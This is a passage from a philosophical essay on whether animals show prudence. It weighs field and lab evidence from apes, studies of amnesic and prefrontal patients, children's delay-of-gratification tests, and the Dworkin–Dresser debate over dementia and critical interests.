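The first heap of hay is the best evidence of foresight. Neither the researchers nor the keepers had seen the animal make one before, so he had probably never been rewarded for it. But he had carried hay as far as the door to rest on outside, so he may have made the heap because he wanted something to sit on near the visitors. The number of hidden projectiles is weaker evidence than it seems, because he put several down at a time, and 15 of them lay under six heaps.

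He also hid projectiles right after a group had left, when he may still have been angry. He was calm when he gathered them in the mornings, which meets Osvath's standard better, but nobody saw how that habit began.

If Santino did foresee a crowd within range, he had foresight about a specific event and used it to prepare an attack on strangers. The attack may have satisfied him, but it was hardly a way of looking after himself.

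### Orangutans that call in the direction they will travel

Male orangutans with large cheek pads give long calls that carry for more than a kilometer. Van Schaik and colleagues compared the direction 15 Sumatran males faced during 1,169 calls with the direction they later traveled. If the two were unrelated, the angle between them would average 90 degrees. The median angle was 45 degrees one hour after a male's first spontaneous call of the day and 59 degrees after five hours. It stayed significantly below 90 for eight hours.

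The males also called just before they went to sleep. These evening calls roughly predicted their direction of travel until four o'clock the next afternoon, about 22 hours later. The median angles between the direction of the call and the direction of travel were roughly 50 to 70 degrees. A male traveling at 60 degrees to his call moves 50 meters in the direction he called for every 100 meters he covers, since cos 60° = 0.5.

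Other orangutans seem to use the calls. Females that had heard one in the evening tended to set off toward it the next morning, while lower-ranking males moved further away. A male probably benefits if females can find him, and an inherited tendency to call toward his goal would be enough for that. Young males might also pick up the habit from older ones. But the goal changes from day to day, so neither explains how a male keeps to a particular direction overnight.

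What a male had learned about his sleeping place would not explain his direction of travel either, because males often made a detour in the morning, probably to feed, and then resumed their earlier direction without going back to where they had called. They seem to have remembered a goal. But a male may just remain attracted to a distant place with fruit or females, face it when he calls, and go there when he wakes. On Hoerl and McCormack's theory, an animal that represents only the present could do this, because the place already exists.

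The result also depends heavily on one animal, the dominant male, who gave 30 of the 41 evening calls. The main statistical test treated his calls as independent of one another.

### Chimpanzees that leave early for figs

Karline Janmaat and her colleagues followed five adult female chimpanzees in the Taï forest of Côte d'Ivoire for 275 full days, during three periods when fruit was scarce. *Wild chimpanzees plan their breakfast time, type, and location* (2014) reports that the females left their nests earlier when their breakfast would be fruit that soon runs out, such as figs, especially if it was far away. The Max Planck Society's *The early chimp gets the fig* adds that the chimpanzees set out before sunrise on a fifth of the mornings when they ate figs for breakfast. Janmaat described mothers and young walking warily through the dark.

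The females left earlier for distant figs than for near ones, as they would if they were allowing for the journey. Eagerness for figs could make a chimpanzee leave early, but eagerness alone should make her leave later for distant figs, because rewards usually lose some of their appeal with delay. The females may have learned to leave earlier for distant trees without thinking about the journey each time. An adult has had many seasons in which to learn that distant trees may be stripped if she arrives late, and a young chimpanzee that travels with its mother can pick up her routine. Inheritance might explain why chimpanzees rise early in general, but not which trees they rise early for.

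The females also tended to build their nests in the direction of the next day's figs. They may have been providing for a hunger they did not yet feel. But fruit was scarce, so they may have gone to bed hungry, and a chimpanzee already on her way to the figs at dusk would naturally sleep along the route. By contrast, *Predictors of Baboon Sleep Site Selection in Gorongosa National Park* (2025) found that baboons slept closer to the last place they had used that day than to the first place they went the next morning.

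Researchers do not always claim that animals plan for future needs. Some wild chimpanzees bring tools to termite nests, which suggests that they set out with a particular nest in mind. *Planning abilities of wild chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes troglodytes) in tool-using contexts* classifies this as at least planning for a current need, such as hunger.

### Chimpanzees that chew bitter pith

Self-medication looks more like prudence, because a sick animal may put up with something unpleasant now and be healthier for it later. Huffman and Seifu (1989), in *Observations on the illness and consumption of a possibly medicinal plant*, describe a female chimpanzee in Tanzania that was listless, constipated and off her food. She stripped the leaves and bark from shoots of *Vernonia amygdalina* and sucked the extremely bitter juice from the pith. She recovered within a day. The local Tongwe people use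 the same plant for similar complaints. Seifu, who had trained in Tongwe medicine, said that Tongwe patients recover about as quickly, according to *The C.H.I.M.P.P. Group*.

*Further Observations on the Use of the Medicinal Plant, Vernonia amygdalina* (Huffman, Gotoh and colleagues, 1993) reports a second case with laboratory evidence. A female chimpanzee called Fatuma had diarrhea when she chewed the pith. Over the next day, the eggs of one intestinal worm in her feces fell from 130 per gram to 15. In other chimpanzees that the researchers sampled repeatedly, the counts more often rose. But the most heavily infected one was a male whose count fell by 510 eggs per gram over 18 days, and nobody saw him chew the pith. He had been eating fig leaves that may also kill worms. Huffman (1996) still described Fatuma's case as the only one documented in detail. The pith may well have helped her,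 but two samples from one animal are not enough to establish that it did.

It is also unclear why Fatuma chewed the pith. Illness might change how bitter things taste to a chimpanzee, as a shortage of salt changes what rats will drink. She might have copied her mother. Or she might have chewed pith during an earlier illness and come to like it because she felt better afterward, as lambs learned to choose their remedies. The delay before recovery counts against this last explanation, since rats did not connect a taste with an illness that began 20 hours later. But chimpanzees may do better than rats, and some relief may come well before full recovery. The remaining possibility is that Fatuma expected the pith to make her well, like the convalescent who finishes her soup without appetite.

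That afternoon, Fatuma rested whenever she could and seemed to wait until the last moment before following her young son, who kept wandering off with his playmates. She was balancing her need for rest against her need to keep him in sight, but she felt both needs at the time, so her behavior is not evidence that she weighed present needs against future ones.

Another chimpanzee remedy is more like the squirrel's storing of nuts. Chimpanzees sometimes fold rough leaves and swallow them whole, which helps to control intestinal worms. *Leaf Surface Roughness Elicits Leaf Swallowing Behavior in Captive Chimpanzees* (2013) describes an experiment in which researchers gave rough and hairless leaves to 42 captive apes, none of which had been known to swallow leaves whole. Two chimpanzees and one bonobo did so with the rough leaves without an example to follow, and six more chimpanzees did so in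 a social setting. The apes always chewed the hairless leaves. So the feel of a leaf can prompt the behavior, and company may encourage it, but the ape need not know anything about worms.

*Animal medical systems from Apis to apes*, a 2025 review, suggests that the resemblance between ape and human remedies may have led some researchers to assume that self-medication requires advanced cognition. Some definitions encourage this assumption. *Pharmacological and behavioral investigation of putative self-medicative plants in Budongo chimpanzee diets* holds that therapeutic self-medication requires a basic awareness of a plant's healing properties, which is the point in dispute.

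A 2026 study, *Chimpanzee-Guided Discovery of a Non-Native Bioactive Plant*, lists observable signs that help to show that a plant works as a medicine. For example, the animal should eat the plant rarely and mostly when ill, and the plant should have little food value but a demonstrable medical effect. But all of these signs would also be present if the animal simply wanted the plant while ill, without any thought of its future health.

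### The orangutan that treated a wound

*Active self-treatment of a facial wound with a biologically active plant* (Laumer, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) reports that observers in Sumatra noticed a fresh wound on the face of Rakus, a male orangutan, in June 2022. Three days later, while eating a liana, he began to chew its leaves without swallowing them. He put the juice on the wound with his fingers for seven minutes. When flies settled on the wound, he covered it with chewed leaves. It closed within five days and showed no sign of infection.

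The liana contains substances that fight bacteria and inflammation, and people use it as a medicine. But a single case does not show that the leaves healed the wound. Rakus rested for about a third of the day in the weeks after his injury, compared with 15 percent in the previous year, and this may also have helped.

Laumer and colleagues suggest that the orangutan could have discovered the treatment by accident. If he touched the wound with juice on his fingers, the pain may have eased at once, which would have encouraged him to do it again. This explains the repetition better than an inherited tendency, since nobody had seen another orangutan in the area do the same in 21 years and 28,000 hours of observation. He might also have learned it from others before he moved there, but nobody knows where he was born. Either way, the wound was probably hurting when he treated it, so he had a present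 reason to treat it.

Chimpanzees also treat wounds, though with insects. Researchers in Gabon had already seen them apply insects to their own wounds 19 times and to another chimpanzee's wounds three times. *Insect applications to open wounds by chimpanzees in the wild* (2025) adds cases from East Africa. In one filmed case, an adolescent female pressed an insect onto a wound on her thigh and put it back when it slipped off. She evidently wanted it there, but the film cannot show whether she expected the wound to heal faster.

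### Records that would make a case stronger

Field studies have some advantages over experiments. Nobody trains the animals or prompts them to prepare, and a chimpanzee that reaches a fig tree too late may miss an important meal. Observers can also follow the same animals for weeks or years. Janmaat (2019), in *What animals do not do or fail to find*, adds that fieldwork can show whether animals in the wild use the abilities seen in captivity. She counted seven studies of planning in captive chimpanzees and only one in wild ones.

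Observers rarely know what an animal has already learned, and this is the main weakness of these observations. Santino had been throwing things at visitors for 13 years before he hid any under hay, and Rakus was already an adult when observers first saw him. A record of an animal's life from birth, with film of the first time it did something new, would rule out many explanations that are still open.

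Selective reporting is another problem. Researchers will publish a report of a wounded orangutan putting leaves on his face, but probably not of one eating the same leaves and ignoring his wound. Janmaat recommends recording what animals do not do, and what they do only under certain conditions. For bitter pith, this would mean counting how often sick and healthy chimpanzees come across the plant and how often each group leaves it alone.

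After an orangutan hung up a tool he was using to rake in rewards, Mulcahy (2018), in *An Orangutan Hangs Up a Tool for Future Use*, tested when the animal would do it again. The orangutan mostly hung the tool up when he could expect to need it soon, and rarely when he could not. He is therefore unlikely to have hung it up by accident, though the experiment involved only one animal and a short wait.

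The most useful record of self-medication would show an animal taking a remedy before it falls ill, as in the test suggested for lambs. Suppose observers have followed a chimpanzee since birth, and she has twice fallen ill after visiting a certain swamp and recovered both times after chewing pith. One evening, while healthy, she chews pith, and the next day she goes to the swamp. She has never chewed pith before other journeys. If she also gave up a meal of ripe figs to reach the plant, that would be good evidence that she foresaw a specific illness and put her future health ahead of food she wanted now, though it would still concern only a single need.

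## People with a limited grip on their own future

People can explain why they do things, whereas a chimpanzee can't tell us why she chews bitter pith. Researchers have also studied people who have lost, or not yet gained, some of the abilities that planning normally uses. Picturing a future event, knowing that it will come, and caring about it are hard to distinguish in an animal, but a person sometimes has one of these abilities without another.

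### K.C. and the money

Kent Cochrane, known to psychologists as K.C., was 30 when a motorcycle accident in 1981 left him with severe brain damage. WashU's *Those with episodic amnesia are not ‘stuck in time’* reports that he could no longer remember events from his past or predict specific events in his future. When Tulving, who devised the spoon test, asked him what he would be doing the next day, he did not know and described his mind as blank.

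The accident destroyed nearly all of his hippocampus but, according to *Memory as Social Glue*, spared his intellect, his language and most of the facts he had learned earlier. He knew that he had graduated from high school but could not remember a single day there. Neurologists call this condition episodic amnesia.

Kwan, Craver and colleagues (2012), in *Future decision-making without episodic mental time travel*, asked K.C. to choose between a smaller sum of money now and a larger one later. He did not always take the money now, as someone with no concern for the future should, or always take the larger sum, as someone indifferent to delay should. Later sums lost value for him at about the same rate as for healthy people, and his choices were as consistent as theirs. But he could not imagine what he would do with the money or explain why he sometimes chose to wait.

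Kwan (2015), in *Individuals with amnesia are not stuck in time*, gave a similar test to K.C. and five other men with amnesia. The later sum was $100 or $2,000, and the delay ranged from a week to ten years. All of them took the future into account in their choices. When Kwan asked them to describe events that might happen to them, K.C. gave so few details that he scored below the first percentile. But one of the others scored in the low average range, and those with milder amnesia did better when she prompted them with something personal instead of a single word. So K.C.'s case is better evidence than the group's that people can choose this way without imagining their future.

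*Individuals with episodic amnesia are not stuck in time* (Craver, Kwan and colleagues, 2014) shows that K.C. also had a good grasp of time in general. He knew that nobody can change the past, and that he could change the future "by doing different things". He put 10 of 15 events from his life in the right order, and four of the five he misplaced were events he did not know about. He had been something of a daredevil before the accident, but on a later questionnaire about attitudes to time, he scored in the first percentile for living for present pleasure and much higher for concern with the future.

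If K.C. was choosing prudently, prudence can rest on general knowledge of the future, such as the knowledge that he would still need money in three years. Korsgaard's account allows for this, since it requires an abstract conception of one's good and not a picture of it. Another amnesic patient, H.M., had even less knowledge to draw on. *Memory, Imagination, and Predicting the Future* reports that when someone asked him what he would do the next day, he answered "whatever is beneficial". One remark is weak evidence, but it suggests that a man with no idea what will happen tomorrow can still think of it as something that could go well or badly for him.

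It is less certain that K.C. was choosing for the sake of his interest. He could give no reason for waiting, so he may have resembled the woman who saves a tenth of her wages because she always has. He was not following one fixed rule, since his choices varied with the sum and the delay. But thirty years of handling money could have given him a sense of what $2,000 in a year is worth, and he could have relied on that without thinking about his own good. The money was also imaginary. It would have helped to see whether he changed his choices when told that prices were about to double.

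### Dread and regret without pictures

Imagining an event might still matter for the emotions that make people prudent, such as dread. People usually discount losses less than gains, and one explanation is that they dread waiting for something bad. *The sign effect in temporal discounting does not require the hippocampus* (Patt, Strang and Verfaellie, 2024) tested six people with amnesia and 14 healthy people. Both groups discounted losses less than gains, by a similar amount. One amnesic man was willing to lose up to $115 now to avoid losing $100 later, and one healthy person would have paid $145.

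Patt and colleagues conclude that people can take dread into account by using general knowledge of themselves. You may know that you hate being in debt without picturing the weeks of worry. Someone who pays $15 to avoid that worry may or may not be acting prudently, but they are clearly not ignoring the future.

K.C. could also explain what regret is, though he could not think of any regrets he had. Some economists and psychologists use anticipated regret to explain a common inconsistency in people's choices. Most people prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80 percent chance of $4,000. But when both chances are cut to a quarter, many prefer a 20 percent chance of $4,000 to a 25 percent chance of $3,000. People may choose the certain $3,000 because they would regret turning it down and ending up with nothing. In *An Allais paradox without mental time travel*, Craver, Cova and colleagues tested the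 prediction that people who cannot imagine their future would not show this pattern. K.C. showed it as much as healthy people did. Either he could take regret into account without imagining it, or the pattern has some other cause.

General knowledge may not explain everything that people with amnesia can do. Verfaellie, Race and Keane argue that damage to the hippocampus and nearby areas may impair general thinking about the future as well as the ability to imagine particular events. Imagining a future event before choosing makes healthy people more willing to wait, but studies disagree about whether it does the same for people with amnesia. Kwan, Craver and colleagues found that it does (*Cueing the personal future to reduce discounting in intertemporal choice*), while Palombo, Keane and Verfaellie (2015) report that it had no effect on their own patients (*How Do Lesion Studies Elucidate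 the Role of the Hippocampus*). Kwan's team used real plans from the patients' diaries, such as a granddaughter's birthday party, while Palombo's team asked patients to imagine something like spending $54 at a bar. This difference may explain the conflicting results, since a man who knows his granddaughter may not need to picture her party to know that he will want to buy her a present.

### Why K.C. tells us less about animals

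K.C. could do without imagined scenes because he understood the words "in ten years" and had learned how jobs, debts and birthdays go while he could still remember his own life. A chimpanzee has no words for ten years and nobody to tell it what old age is like, so K.C.'s case doesn't show that an animal can also do without imagining its future. Nor do we know whether K.C. could have acquired his general knowledge of the future if he had been unable from birth to remember or imagine events.

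There is also evidence that the same brain damage matters more when people choose the way animals do. In *The Hippocampus Contributes to Temporal Discounting*, Patt, Hunsberger and colleagues (2023) gave seven people with amnesia the usual questions about imaginary money, which they answered normally. They then chose between seeing a photograph at once, partly hidden behind black lines, and waiting up to 25 seconds to see all of it. They actually sat through the delay each time.

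Healthy people became much less willing to wait as the delay grew. At some delay within the 25 seconds, 13 of the 16 would have settled for about half a photograph immediately, compared with two of the seven people with amnesia. The other five mostly kept waiting. The people with amnesia enjoyed the photographs as much as the healthy people did, so the difference was not due to how much they liked the reward. Rats with similar damage also choose abnormally, but most studies have found them less willing to wait. Patt and colleagues suggest that people can answer questions about money from what they already know, but have to use recent experience to judge the value of a photograph after 14 seconds.

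Animals in choice experiments are always in the second situation, so K.C.'s case is no evidence that they can choose prudently without imagining the future. But it does weaken one argument against animal prudence. K.C. would probably have failed the spoon test, yet he knew that he had a future and that his actions could change it. An animal that fails to picture a particular event might also know something general about the future, but an experimenter would have to show that it does.

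### Knowing the consequences and ignoring them

Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, in the lower middle part of the front of the brain, can have almost the opposite effect. *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 1994) describes a patient called E.V.R. who often made decisions against his own best interest and did not learn from his mistakes. His intellect and memory were intact, and he solved social problems and ethical dilemmas about as well as anyone else when researchers described them to him.

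Bechara and colleagues invented a card game, now known as the Iowa Gambling Task, to study this in the laboratory. A player starts with a loan of $2,000 in play money and draws 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. Every card pays something, and some also carry a penalty that the player cannot predict.

| Deck | Winnings from 10 cards | Penalties from 10 cards | Net result of 10 cards | Net result at the same rate over 100 cards |
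|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | $1,000 | $1,250 | −$250 | −$2,500 |
| C or D | $500 | $250 | +$250 | +$2,500 |

At these rates, a player who drew only from decks A and B would have lost the whole loan after 80 cards. The 44 healthy players tried all the decks, liked A and B at first, and then moved to C and D. E.V.R. and six similar patients kept going back to A and B. Like healthy players, they avoided a deck for a while after a large penalty, but the patients soon returned to it. E.V.R. did no better when retested a month later, the day after that, and six months later.

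Neither unusual greed for rewards nor indifference to penalties explains the patients' choices. When the researchers made another version in which the penalties came immediately and the rewards later, the penalties influenced the patients more than the rewards did. Bechara and colleagues concluded that the patients could call to mind what would happen but did not act on it. *Failure to Respond Autonomically to Anticipated Future Outcomes* (1996) adds a possible cause. Healthy players began to sweat slightly before they drew from a risky deck, but patients with this damage sweated only after they had won or lost, so perhaps the thought of a loss no longer felt bad to them.

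Later work has made the card game harder to interpret. According to *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, people with hippocampal damage also do badly at it, but they favor no deck and seem not to learn which decks are good. The psychologists Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah pointed out in 2005 that decks A and B look better at the start, so a player has to unlearn an early preference. When they rearranged the cards to remove that advantage, patients with ventromedial damage played normally. These patients' trouble with the original game may therefore have come from failing to change a learned preference rather than from neglecting the future.

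Describing the patients' problem as "myopia" for the future also suggests that the game requires more foresight than it does. Even healthy players with excellent memories could not work out the net gain from each deck. They had to rely on an impression of which decks were good, which a cached value would supply. A rat could in principle do well at such a game, so doing badly at it does not show that a person is unmoved by a conception of his long-term good.

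E.V.R.'s life is better evidence of this than his card playing. He could talk sensibly about consequences but repeatedly made choices that damaged him. Thinking about the future may still influence such patients somewhat, though. *The role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in reward valuation and future thinking* reports that 12 of them discounted future money more steeply than 41 healthy people, but became more willing to wait when the researchers had them imagine personal events at the time of the later reward.

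Korsgaard is therefore right to treat having a conception of one's good and being moved by it as separate requirements. If E.V.R. had been unable to speak, someone watching him would probably have decided that he had no idea of his future. We could make the same mistake about an animal. But E.V.R. had learned about consequences while his brain was healthy. *Impairment of social and moral behavior related to early damage* (Anderson, Bechara and colleagues, 1999) describes two adults who had suffered prefrontal damage before they were 16 months old. They too were insensitive to future consequences, but unlike E.V.R. they also reasoned badly about social and moral problems. We cannot be sure from only two people, but a creature that had never been moved by its future might not come to understand it well.

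### Stickers and pretzels

Children start without prudence, and psychologists can observe them acquiring it. Zhang, Vohs and Carlson (2024) call preschoolers "notoriously poor" at delaying gratification and saving limited resources.

Thompson, Barresi and Moore (1997), in *The Development of Future-Oriented Prudence and Altruism in Preschoolers*, let children aged three to five choose how to use stickers. In some choices, a child could give up a sticker now to have stickers later. In others, she could share with a research assistant, either now or later. Sharing now did not depend on age. But children who saved for themselves also tended to wait so that the assistant would get stickers later, and both tendencies increased with age. Children under four did significantly less of either.

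This result fits Nagel's view that prudence and altruism have the same structure, since a prudent person considers her own future desires and an altruistic person considers other people's. The children may have been learning to do both at about the same time. A simpler explanation is that older children are better at waiting, which both kinds of delayed choice required. This would also explain why immediate sharing did not depend on age.

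Even very young children respond to the size of a later reward. Garon, Longard and colleagues (2012), in *Making decisions about now and later*, found that 90 children aged two to four chose to wait more often as the number of stickers rose from one to four. Pigeons and monkeys also weigh amount against delay, so their waiting is not yet a sign of prudence, and the children may simply have wanted more stickers.

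Providing for a future need that conflicts with a present one is harder. In 2006, the psychologists Cristina Atance and Andrew Meltzoff gave salty pretzels to some children aged three to five, then asked all of them whether they would like pretzels or water when they came back the next day. The children who had not eaten pretzels mostly chose pretzels, but the thirsty children mostly chose water, as if they would still be thirsty the next day. The five-year-olds did no better than the three-year-olds.

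This is weaker evidence than it looks that small children, like animals on the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, cannot look past their present needs. In 2017, Hannah Kramer and her colleagues tried a similar test on older children and adults, and many of them also chose water. Some may have thought that water would be nice tomorrow, but the result suggests that a strong present need can distort a choice about the future even in people who understand that the need will pass. An ape or a jay that fails such a test may therefore still be capable of foresight.

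None of these tests requires a child to weigh one future need against another. A four-year-old who saves stickers has shown no more of an overall conception of her good than a jay that stores food for the next morning. We expect her to acquire one because she will grow up among people who talk to her about saving, health and what she will be when she is older.

### Margo's sandwiches

Dementia can take away a person's conception of their long-term good. *Subjective Time in Dementia* reports that people with Alzheimer's disease or milder impairment discount later rewards more steeply as their memory and their ability to imagine the future get worse. The steeper discounting probably has other causes as well, because K.C. made normal choices despite a more complete loss of episodic memory, and Alzheimer's disease damages much more than memory for events.

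Philosophers have argued about what is good for people in this condition. In 1991, a medical student, Andrew Firlik, described Margo, a 54-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease. She enjoyed peanut butter and jelly sandwiches, painted the same picture again and again, and read mysteries, although her place in the book changed from day to day. Firlik thought she was one of the happiest people he had known. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin asked what doctors should do if Margo, while still well, had signed a document refusing treatment for any other serious illness she developed once she had dementia.

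Dworkin's answer depends on two kinds of interest. People have *experiential interests* in things they enjoy, such as good food or watching football, which matter only because of how they feel. They also have *critical interests* in things they think it would be a mistake not to want, such as being close to their children or doing good work. Critical interests rest on a view of what makes a whole life go well. Dworkin thought that a person with advanced dementia no longer has such a view, because she has lost the sense of a past joined to a future. But he thought she keeps the critical interests she formed earlier, since her last years are still part of the same life. So on his view, if Margo had believed that spending her last years with dementia would spoil her life, doctors should respect her earlier decision and let her die, even though she is happy.

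On Dworkin's account, a creature that never had a view of its life as a whole would have no critical interests to keep, so a dog's good consists of its experiential interests. Margo may be as unable as the dog to think about next year, but she has an interest in how her life ends that the dog lacks. A creature can therefore have a long-term interest that it cannot now conceive of, but only if it once could. Velleman's requirement that a creature be capable of caring about its life has a similar result if a lost capacity counts.

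Rebecca Dresser, an American legal scholar, replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that doctors should act on the patient's present interests. She doubted that most people care as much as Dworkin supposed about giving their lives a coherent shape, since many just adjust to what happens. A healthy person also knows little about what dementia will be like for her, and once she is demented she can no longer revise her decision based on experience. Drawing on Parfit, Dresser also raised the possibility that dementia changes a person so much psychologically that the advance directive binds someone other than the person who signed it. Margo enjoys her life, and withholding treatment would sacrifice her present good to plans she no longer has.

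On Dresser's view, Margo's interests are much like a dog's. Both have an interest in treatment that will let them go on enjoying themselves, and neither needs to understand this to have that interest. The vet's injection is good for the dog for the same reason that antibiotics would be good for Margo. Dworkin's defenders can object that this leaves out something that mattered to Margo for 50 years. But they have no similar objection about the dog, so the dispute over Margo gives no reason to doubt that a dog has welfare interests beyond the present moment.

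In *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska agreed that values matter more than mere enjoyment, but denied that a person needs a view of her whole life to have them. If we value something, we think it would be a mistake to stop caring about it, whereas we might be glad to lose a craving. Jaworska described a patient called Dr. B, who had trouble remembering the date and where he was. He was proud to take part in a psychologist's research, which he regarded as serious scientific work, and he looked down on the daily activities at his care center. In her view, he still had critical interests, and the people around him should have helped him act on them.

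If Jaworska is right, a creature that never had a view of its life could in principle have critical interests. It would have to value something, not just want it, and it is not obvious how an animal could show this. A dog that is miserable when its owner leaves wants him back, but to conclude that it values him, we would need some sign that it would regard losing the attachment itself as a loss. Dr. B could show the difference through his pride and his contempt, and he had also learned to value science long before he became ill. In later work, Jaworska argued that caring about something can consist in a lasting pattern of emotions, without any reflection on one's own desires. An animal might meet that condition more easily, and on this view some of Frankfurt's wantons can care about things.

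Caring about things is still not prudence. Dr. B cared about science, and the dog may care about its owner, but both can do so without thinking about their own good. Someone in Dr. B's condition could also value his own health, and take his medicine because he thinks it will do him good, with no idea what year it is or how long he has left. Butler would have called that self-love. Korsgaard's phrase "overall or long-term good" covers it only if a person can care about his overall good without thinking about the long term.
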